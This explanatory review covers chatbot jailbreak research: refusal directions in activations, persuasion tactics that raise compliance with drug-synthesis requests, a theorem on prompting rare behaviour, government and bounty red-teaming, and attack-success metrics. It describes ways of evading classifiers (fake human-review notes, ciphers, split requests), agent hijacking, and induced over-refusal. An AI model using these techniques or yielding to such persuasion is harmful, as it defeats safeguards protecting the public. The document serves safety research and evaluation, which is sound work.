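These experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, and developers may since have trained their leading models differently. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described shallow safety training as the known state of current models. It proposes having the model assess the request and reach a decision before starting the reply, so that training affects the assessment rather than a stock phrase. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, is more cautious. It accepts that the evidence fits selected models and settings, but not that safety as a whole is just a filter added on top.

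*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal activity become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. If so, a model that continues such a reply has the information it needs to stop, but training has failed to connect that information to a refusal.

### A direction for refusal

The way a model processes text helps explain how it might register harm without refusing. At each stage, the model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers call activations. They often treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers, and the activations can lie at different distances along it.

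Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chatbots with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each model's activations, they found one direction that distinguished harmful from harmless requests and largely controlled refusal. When they removed that direction, the model answered harmful requests that it had nearly always refused. When they added it, the model refused harmless requests. Gemma, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results show that the direction helps cause refusal.

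Removing the mechanism behind refusals did little to the models' other abilities. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's score on a broad test of knowledge went from 79.9% to 79.8%. Scores did fall consistently on a test of common misconceptions, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Safety training had evidently left the models' knowledge in place and added a fairly separate mechanism that controlled whether they used it.

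A prompt can affect a chatbot's activations even though the user cannot edit them directly. Arditi and colleagues tested one automatically generated string on their smallest model, a version of Qwen with 1.8 billion parameters. When the string was added to harmful requests, the model's activations along the refusal direction were very weak, much as they were for harmless requests. A random string of the same length did not have this effect. The parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request, but with the string added they drew largely on the string. This is the most direct link between the refusal direction and an actual jailbreak, but it comes from one string and one small model.

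Other safeguards can make up for some of the loss. Llama 2 normally ran with a system prompt containing explicit safety guidelines. After the researchers removed the refusal direction from its seven-billion-parameter version, it gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without that prompt and 22.6% with it. Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for larger or proprietary models, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

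*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. It examined 11 categories of refusal in three open-weight models, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, and a few of these directions were almost unrelated. Yet pushing the activations along any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories.

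*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further corrections. One group found families of directions that could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. This fits the finding about long harmful replies in *Any-Depth Alignment*, and it gives defenders a signal to look for.

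### Detecting and predicting jailbreaks

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for signs of jailbreaks in the internal activity of eight open models, some with safety training and some without. Jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts produced patterns different enough for a simple classifier to tell apart. The researchers then used these patterns to choose which layers, or successive stages of processing, a model should skip when a prompt looked like a jailbreak. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved the model's normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

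Kadali and Papalexakis ran that last test on a Llama model with eight billion parameters whose safety training had already been removed. This makes it easier to attribute the improvement to their method, but it leaves open how much the method would add to a chatbot with working safeguards. Changing the replies to 6% of harmless prompts would also be a serious drawback for a popular service. They caution that a layer in which jailbreaks stand out does not necessarily cause them.

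*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) aims to score a prompt from the activity in a model's middle layers as the model reads it, without extra training. Like the method of Kadali and Papalexakis, it requires access to the model's internals, which developers have for their own chatbots but outside testers usually lack.

Outsiders can still use a model's replies to predict how susceptible it is to jailbreaks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected replies from 82 models by 24 providers and mapped the models by how similarly they answered. They could then identify the most susceptible quarter of models using each new model's position on the map and its results on about 50 test prompts, instead of the 2,622 needed for a full evaluation. This method scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score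 about 0.25.

Harmless questions worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones for placing the models on the map. Helm and colleagues take this to mean that the map captures how a model responds in general, not its weakness on a particular subject. In the test that produced the 0.94, they counted any reply of reasonable length as a successful jailbreak if it contained no stock refusal phrase, so the method predicts how readily a model will answer rather than how harmful its answers will be.

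### Ordinary persuasion

Some ways of making a model more willing to answer need no technical knowledge. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven tactics from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion. The group, based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and including Cialdini, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer, for help making regulated drugs.

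For each tactic, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a similar one that did not. They tried both prompts on every model with six substances, 500 times each, for a total of 126,000 conversations. An automated judge rated each reply as a refusal, a partial answer that withheld key details, or a full answer, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people. Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% without the tactics to 51.3% with them.

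| Tactic | Idea behind it | Compliance without | Compliance with |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Authority | The request comes from a respected expert | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already agreed to something milder | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
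| Social proof | Other people do the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The person asking is family | 23% | 45% |

The finding that these tactics increase compliance is well supported. Compliance rose for all seven tactics on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The sizes of the increases are less informative. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the tactics because the results depended heavily on how they worded each one. The surrounding scene also mattered, as compliance without a tactic ranged from 19% to 57%. The 35.3% rate is not a measure of how often these models help with drug synthesis in general, because the researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused.

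*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, had tested the tactics on the older GPT-4o mini. Compliance rose much more than in the newer models, from 33.4% to 72.1% over 28,000 conversations. The newer models may have resisted better because they reason before answering, and they sometimes identified the user's flattery in their reasoning. But the two increases are not directly comparable, because the earlier study used an easier request, asking the model to insult the user.

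Meincke and colleagues do not know exactly why persuasion works on language models. They think models most likely learn the pattern from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments. Training on human feedback may strengthen it by rewarding polite and cooperative replies. This is close to competing objectives, with social pressure pushing the model further toward helpfulness. The researchers call the weakness "sociological, not technical", which seems overstated, since their own explanation is about what models learn from training data and feedback.

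Lennart Meincke says in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* that people can get past protections "with basic persuasion techniques". The experiment supports this for borderline requests, which a model might either answer or refuse. It is weaker evidence that flattery would get someone help with a biological weapon.

### A theorem about behaviour that training makes rare

These experiments don't rule out that better safety training will eventually close the gaps. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) address this question with a mathematical proof in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They model a chatbot as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before anyone types a prompt, the badly behaved source has a small weight, α, and the other has weight 1 − α. Safety training makes α smaller.

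A prompt changes the balance. The odds that the chatbot will continue like the badly behaved source are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)],

where P₋ is the probability that the badly behaved source would have produced the prompt, and P₊ the probability that the well-behaved source would have. Text that only the bad source would be likely to write therefore raises its share of what comes next. This resembles what happens when someone reads an unsigned letter and grows surer with every sentence about who wrote it.

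The proof needs two further assumptions. First, the bad source's average score must be no higher than some negative number, γ, whatever the prompt, on a scale from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. Second, the two sources must remain distinguishable, so that each new sentence from the bad source raises the logarithm of the odds that the text came from that source by more than a fixed amount, β, on average. Each sentence therefore multiplies those odds by about e to the power β or more.

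Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any α above zero, some prompt will bring the average score of the chatbot's next sentence to within any chosen margin, ε, of γ. They also show that a prompt of this many sentences is long enough:

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β.

The prompt an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad source becomes rarer, which is discouraging for developers. Suppose β is 10, ε is 0.1 and the bad source starts with a weight of one in a billion. The formula then gives a prompt of about 2.4 sentences. If further training makes the bad source a thousand times rarer, the length rises only to about 3.1 sentences. Training that reduces a behaviour without removing it therefore makes the attacker write a little more but does not stop the attack.

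The researchers extend the result to several common defences. A protective system prompt forces the attacker to write a longer prompt, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the attacker must write more in total to outweigh the chatbot's well-behaved replies. Generating several replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only the logarithm of the number of replies to the formula.

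An experiment on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave results close to the theory, and the chatbot's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences. Nobody can extract the badly behaved source from a real model, so the researchers used a second model that they had trained to behave badly. They tested behaviours such as disagreeableness, which are much milder than help with a weapon. They also found signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would partly cancel the benefit, though they left this as a conjecture.

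The theorem is weaker than the claim that any possible behaviour can be prompted. It requires the model to contain a source that keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt, rather than just a small chance of one bad sentence, and real models may not divide so neatly. Qi and colleagues tried training a model to return to a refusal after a harmful start, which might make such a source less persistent as well as rarer. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, while someone seeking technical help needs a long and accurate answer. Finally, the proof builds its prompt from text drawn from the bad source, which a real attacker cannot access.

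Wolf and colleagues analyse what a model with fixed parameters will write, but a public chatbot includes more than its model. The defence that keeps the best of several replies comes closest to a classifier, but it must always return a reply, even if the prompt has made all of them bad. A classifier can block every reply, and it can also reject the prompt before it reaches the model. The developer can limit the length of prompts or close the account of someone who keeps attempting jailbreaks. A chatbot could therefore be secure even if its model alone is not.

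The theorem does not show that any actual system is secure, either, because an attacker can try to deceive the classifier as well. For example, Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that a simpler classifier cannot recognise a harmful request written in an encoding that the model can read but the classifier cannot.

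## How is a chatbot stress-tested, and by whom?

To find out which prompts will jailbreak a chatbot, someone has to attack the finished system, with its classifiers and account rules in place. Proofs and small experiments can explain why the chatbot is vulnerable, but they don't identify those prompts. Hobbyists attacked chatbots without a plan in 2022 and 2023. By 2025, the large developers were running organised campaigns with outside specialists, including two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST.

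OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of this work on the same day in September 2025, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, respectively. Because the companies wrote these accounts themselves, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly refers readers to them, they are better evidence of how the testing works than of how well the safeguards performed.

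### The steps of a campaign

A stress-testing campaign begins with a decision about what the safeguards must prevent. For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. Its classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They also block high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, because Anthropic can't yet restrict access to trusted users. They allow some lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and should allow harmless ones, such as debugging. Without these categories, a tester who got Fable 5 to scan a website could not tell whether that was a serious failure.

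Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities only if other widely available models could not find them. A reply that counts as a failure one month may therefore be acceptable a few months later, after a competitor releases a better model.

The next step is to write the test requests. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays outsiders for jailbreaks and gives accepted testers a set of harmful questions about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for a single prompt that would get all five of its questions answered from a new chat without setting off moderation. A fixed set of questions makes attacks easier to compare and stops testers from claiming a prize for one lucky answer. But testers who are paid only for biology have little reason to look for weaknesses elsewhere.

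The developer must also decide how much to show the testers. An ordinary attacker has an account and sees only the chatbot's replies. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off some protections so that AISI could examine others separately, and disabled the system that bans accounts. Anthropic let government testers see its classifiers' scores. Testers could use the scores to see whether a small change had brought a prompt closer to getting through, whereas an ordinary user learns only that the system blocked it.

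This access speeds up the search, but it makes a successful attack harder to interpret. Towards the end of the 2025 campaign, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing them triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably catch and eventually ban a real attacker who tried the same thing. That is plausible if the attacker uses one account, but less reassuring if they can spread the attempts over many accounts that OpenAI fails to connect.

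In the *State of Jailbreaks* talk, Davies measures a model's safeguards by how long his AISI team needed to break them, though he calls this measure "pretty rough". The time depends on the team's skill and on what it already knows, since a public attack may work in minutes. Even so, the time is more informative than whether the team succeeded, because the team had eventually jailbroken every model it tested. A report that testers found nothing means little unless it also gives how long they looked.

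AISI started probing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. Anthropic describes several weaknesses that government testers found in its classifiers. The testers could fool one classifier with a false note that a person had already reviewed the text. Other classifiers missed harmful requests that were written in cipher or split into harmless-looking pieces.

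CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, shows why testers may need skills beyond writing prompts. The team found two software flaws that at first seemed useless because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. According to OpenAI, the combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. This was closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, since the user would have been the victim. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

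Testers must also grade the replies, which they can compare with a full answer from a helpful-only model. They then report their findings to the developer, which decides what to change. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. When one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that other attacks could also exploit, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

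The last step is to test again. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government restricted the model in response. Anthropic checked which other models could find the same vulnerabilities, trained a new classifier against the technique, and had CAISI test both the old and new safeguards. The new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. That rate applies only to the reported technique, which an attacker can vary, as Shen and colleagues did with a prompt that OpenAI had partly blocked.

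### Experts, programs and crowds

The early studies used less specialised testers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic analysed nearly 39,000 attacks by the company's crowd workers on models of several sizes. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained with human feedback, but the other kinds of model showed no clear trend with size.

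Open-ended conversation let crowd workers discover harms that nobody had listed, including unethical advice that contained no offensive language. But crowd workers usually can't tell whether laboratory instructions would work, so developers now rely more on specialists for tests involving weapons. The AISI team that tested OpenAI's safeguards included experts in attacking models and experts in biosecurity.

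In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues tried to replace the human attacker with a language model. The model wrote test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. This costs far less than paying people to write questions, but the classifier will miss any harm it has not learned to recognise, and the questions may cover only what the question-writing model tends to write about.

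Newer programs adjust their attacks based on the target's responses. Anthropic reports that government testers built one that started with a weak jailbreak and improved it until it became universal. In February 2026, UK AISI announced another, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that tests only with a fixed list of old prompts will miss these attacks.

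Public contests bring in people a company would not have thought to hire. At the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, from cybersecurity to human rights. Each person had only 50 minutes at a time, so the contest could reveal many kinds of mistake but was unlikely to produce an attack that takes days to develop.

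Online arenas have since removed that time limit. In a 2025 contest run by the company Gray Swan with AISI's support, participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules, mostly through prompt injection. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, succeeded, but most agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The 3% isn't a skilled attacker's chance of success, because it includes beginners' attempts, failed experiments and repeated tries.

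Contests also let the same people attack many models. Using data from a contest with Gray Swan, Davies found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Davies attributes the much larger recent improvements to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training. That investment would also explain why the same model can resist requests about biology for hours but other harmful requests for only minutes.

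### Paying for jailbreaks

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Chatbot developers were slower to pay for reports of harmful replies. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found such flaws. Anthropic was then expanding an invitation-only programme that offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain.

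By 2026, both large bounty programmes had become permanent and more generous. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, and gives accepted testers free access to a model with its current safeguards. OpenAI (2026) raised its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. Both programmes select testers by application and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

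Anthropic finds that bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. Bounties also attract only people who accept their terms. The company decides how much a finding is worth, using a grading scheme that testers can't see. Someone who distrusts that process, wants to publish, or can sell the jailbreak for more may never apply, so an unclaimed reward is weak evidence that no jailbreak exists.

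### Government testers before release

Government testers can examine a system before its public release, and they know things about weapons and foreign intelligence services that a company may not. UK AISI says it tests safeguards to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers improve their security. CAISI has a similar role in the United States. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow testing in classified environments.

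By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Not all of them were jailbreak attempts. Developers often give CAISI models with fewer safeguards or none, which lets it measure what a model can do if every safeguard fails. Testers need the complete system to learn how likely that failure is. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

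Both countries' arrangements began as voluntary agreements, so developers had considerable freedom to decide what to do about a problem found late. Before GPT-5.5's release in 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks after six hours of expert work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. Transformer still thought nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards were good enough.

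That criticism seems fair even if OpenAI's fix worked. A government test gives the public an independent opinion only if the government also tests the version people will use and can publish the result. In the Fable 5 case, CAISI tested the new safeguards, but Anthropic, rather than CAISI, announced the favourable verdict.

### What happens to a finding

A person who discovers a jailbreak alone has fewer options than AISI or CAISI. They can report it privately, publish it or keep it secret. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) argue that private reporting often fails. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

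In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. Google and Meta also exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a bad reply but not explain the technique that produced it.

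Google's reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both points can be true. No company has removed the underlying weaknesses in safety training, but OpenAI and Anthropic have blocked many particular attacks, which they could do only after someone told them about those attacks.

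Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from inviting reports. A victim's lawyers might use a report as evidence that the company knew about a danger and was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as a possible motive but have no direct evidence that it explains any company's silence.

They also write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has no safe way to tell a developer about a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons. This may be too sweeping, because in January 2026 Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form that anyone could use to submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no NDA. Researchers receive no payment, but they may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to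 other developers.

The bounty programmes are much stricter about disclosure. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal any jailbreak without its consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for GPT-5.5 covered every prompt, reply and finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a tester bound by such terms may not be free to warn a second company whose chatbot has the same weakness. This is a practical problem because attacks that work on one model often work on others.

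Some people who find jailbreaks keep them secret without having signed any agreement to do so. In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator reportedly said he was withholding a universal technique. This was unusual for someone whom Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* associates with "radical transparency" and who had turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic. Withholding a technique keeps it from people who would misuse it, but unless the finder tells the developer, the weakness remains for someone else to discover and nobody can check that the technique works. Pliny's claim about Fable 5 a month earlier had been hard to settle even though, as SecurityWeek reported, he supported it with screenshots.

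### The dispute over openness

A researcher who tests a chatbot without the company's permission risks account suspension, because testing means asking for things the terms of use forbid. AISI did not face this risk because OpenAI had turned off its bans for the test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to give independent researchers similar protection. They proposed a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and a technical one that would protect those people's accounts from suspension.

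A criminal can also claim to be a researcher, and a monitoring system detects the same harmful requests from both. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted institutions, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended users a fair appeal. Vouching would help academics more than the amateurs who wrote most of the early jailbreaks. Amateurs could also appeal, but only after the company had interrupted their work.

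Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to keeping jailbreaks secret permanently, but they accept that nobody should post a powerful one before the developer has fixed it. They write that the militant group Boko Haram reportedly trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attacks, which supports the case for secrecy. In ordinary software security, a researcher traditionally waits a few months while the company repairs the flaw, then publishes. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

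Patching a software flaw removes it, but a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work after small changes, on another company's chatbot, or on an open-weight model that nobody can update. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. This is a good reason to keep the exact prompt secret for longer, but a much weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the company took to respond.

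Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful replies, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies immediately. Eventually, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected developer and publish statistics on how quickly each one responded. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre, though its success depends on whether the developers respond.

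Other critics worry less about misuse than about the value of the research. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the security researcher Javier Rando complained that jailbreaking was becoming a contest for better scores, with paper after paper attacking known weaknesses. Rando wanted researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability instead.

If a familiar attack still works on a chatbot with millions of users, it is worth reporting so the developer can fix it, but it does not necessarily merit a paper. The jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards was more valuable than one more working prompt because it revealed a weakness that many different prompts could exploit.

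## When does an attempt count as a success?

Researchers usually summarize an attack's results with one number, the attack success rate (ASR). It depends on the attack and the chatbot, as well as how many tries the attacker gets and who or what judges the replies. Researchers, including Zou and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, have made very different choices about the number of tries and the judge.

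### Goals, tries and judges

A typical test starts with a list of n harmful requests, or goals. The attacker collects up to K responses to each goal, and a judge marks each response 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Under the common definition, which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out, a goal counts as a success if any of its responses passes:

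ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₜ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ).

Here qᵢ is a goal, yᵢₜ is the response to it on try t, and J is the judge's mark. The maximum is 1 if at least one response to the goal passes, so the sum counts the goals that succeed.

Suppose a researcher tries 50 goals five times each, and 20 of the goals produce one passing response apiece. The attack success rate (ASR) is 40%, although only 20 of the 250 responses, or 8%, passed. In the Microsoft paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the term misleading because the rate is the share of goals the attacker reaches, while the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed.

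Extra tries raise the ASR even if the attack gets no better. If each response to a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K responses succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

At p = 0.01, one try succeeds 1% of the time. With 90 tries the chance of at least one success is about 60%.

Real attacks fit this formula only roughly. Many attack programs revise each prompt based on the last response, so their tries are not independent. Goals also differ in difficulty. If half the goals had a p of 0.02 and the other half could never succeed, the average would still be 0.01, but 90 tries would give an ASR of about 42%, and the ASR could never exceed 50%. Converting a one-try rate into a 90-try rate therefore requires knowing how much the goals differ.

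A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successful attacks. If the chatbot gives 50 harmless replies to one goal, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, so a chatbot that never produced anything harmful would seem to fail on nearly two-thirds of the goals. With a 1% error rate, it would still seem to fail on about 39.5%. These figures assume independent mistakes. A judge that consistently misclassified one style of reply would instead make most of its mistakes on the goals that provoke that style.

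### Four kinds of judge

The shop's assistant can show how judges differ. Suppose a tester tries to make it compare the shop's kettles with the rival's. The assistant might apologise and decline, cheerfully agree but say only that prices vary, or list the price of every kettle in both shops.

Keyword matching, the simplest method, counts any reply without stock refusal phrases as a success, including the empty but cheerful one. How a trained classifier labels the empty reply depends on whether its labelled training examples included similar ones. A language model with a written rubric can give the empty reply a low mark and the price list a high one. A person can do the same and also check whether the prices are right.

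*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. Of these, 100 were harmless examples that resembled harmful ones.

| Judge | Kind | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies wrongly passed | Successes missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal phrases | Keyword matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
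| Llama Guard | Trained classifier | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | Trained classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Trained classifier | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | Model with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Model with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Keyword matching performed little better than chance, and nearly all its errors counted failed attacks as successes. It remains popular because it is free and always classifies the same text the same way. Llama Guard, by contrast, missed most of the real successes. The two large models did best, but even they counted at least a tenth of the harmless replies as successes, which is far too many for a test that makes dozens of attempts at each goal. Chao and colleagues chose the Llama model over GPT-4 because anyone can download it, whereas OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4.

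Human ratings are the standard for all these comparisons, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, spent their whole $2,500 budget to have five people rate 1,361 responses. Raters also disagree. The three experts who labelled replies for JailbreakBench agreed about 95% of the time, but pairs of raters in a later study, who had six categories to choose from, agreed on only 79% to 85% of replies. Much of this disagreement is over borderline answers, where raters first have to decide what "success" means.

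### Scoring how useful an answer is

Souly and colleagues developed their scoring method, StrongREJECT, because many papers reported success rates near 100% for jailbreaks that seemed to produce little of use. The paper that introduced one translation attack reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 in a single little-used language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

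Their judge is a language model that reads the forbidden question and the reply, explains its reasoning and then gives three ratings. The first, r, is 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The others, s and c, rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the reply is. The score is

(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8.

The two ratings, s and c, are combined into a score of (s + c − 2)/8, which ranges from 0 to 1. An answer with s = 4 and c = 5 scores 7/8, or 0.875, while a vague answer with s = 2 and c = 2 scores 2/8, or 0.25. Keyword matching would count both as full successes. A refusal scores 0 whatever its ratings.

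To turn scores into an ASR, researchers must choose a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success, which means that s and c must add up to at least 7. Two sets of replies can have the same average score but different ASRs. If ten replies all score 0.375, the ASR is zero. If three replies score 1, one scores 0.75 and six are refusals, the average is still 0.375 but the ASR is 40%.

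Souly and colleagues tested the StrongREJECT rubric on replies from four models to 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rubric overrated the replies by an average of 0.012 compared with human ratings, while keyword matching overrated them by 0.484 and OpenAI's moderation filter underrated them by 0.161. The researchers attribute much of the usual exaggeration of jailbreak success to jailbreaks that make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well.

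StrongREJECT replaced many of the questions that earlier researchers had used. Of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set from Zou and colleagues, 24 asked for instructions for making a bomb, so an attack that worked on that subject was counted as a success many times. A question in Shen and colleagues' collection asked whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" but listed no symptoms. The 313 StrongREJECT questions all have checkable answers that a person with internet access could write up within an hour. This makes the replies easier to grade and safer to publish. But it also means that a high score shows only that the model gave a specific, convincing answer, which could still be wrong and which the attacker could probably have found elsewhere.

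### What the 2024 benchmarks standardised

In early 2024, researchers could rarely compare one paper's success rates with another's. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different ways of running the tests. Some researchers cut replies off sooner than others before judging them, which alone could change the success rate by up to 30%. *HarmBench* fixed the length at 512 tokens. It also supplied 510 harmful behaviours, including 110 that involved images, and a trained classifier to judge the results. Mazeika and colleagues used it to test 18 attacks on 33 models and found that no attack worked well on every model and no model resisted every attack.

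HarmBench counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker wants, even if it fails, for example by writing malicious code that would not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. StrongREJECT would give an attempt a score of zero if it got the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness. HarmBench's rule suits a developer who wants to know whether safety training failed, while StrongREJECT comes closer to measuring what an attacker gained.

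JailbreakBench used fewer requests than HarmBench but standardised more of the process. Chao and colleagues wrote or collected 100 harmful requests, and published the prompts that earlier attacks had produced so that others could rerun them. A public leaderboard ranked attacks and defences. People who submitted an attack could not use the benchmark's judge to develop it, because they might have found prompts that fooled the judge without jailbreaking the chatbot. JailbreakBench set the standard reply length at 150 tokens, so the two main benchmarks used different reply lengths, although HarmBench had shown that this setting was important.

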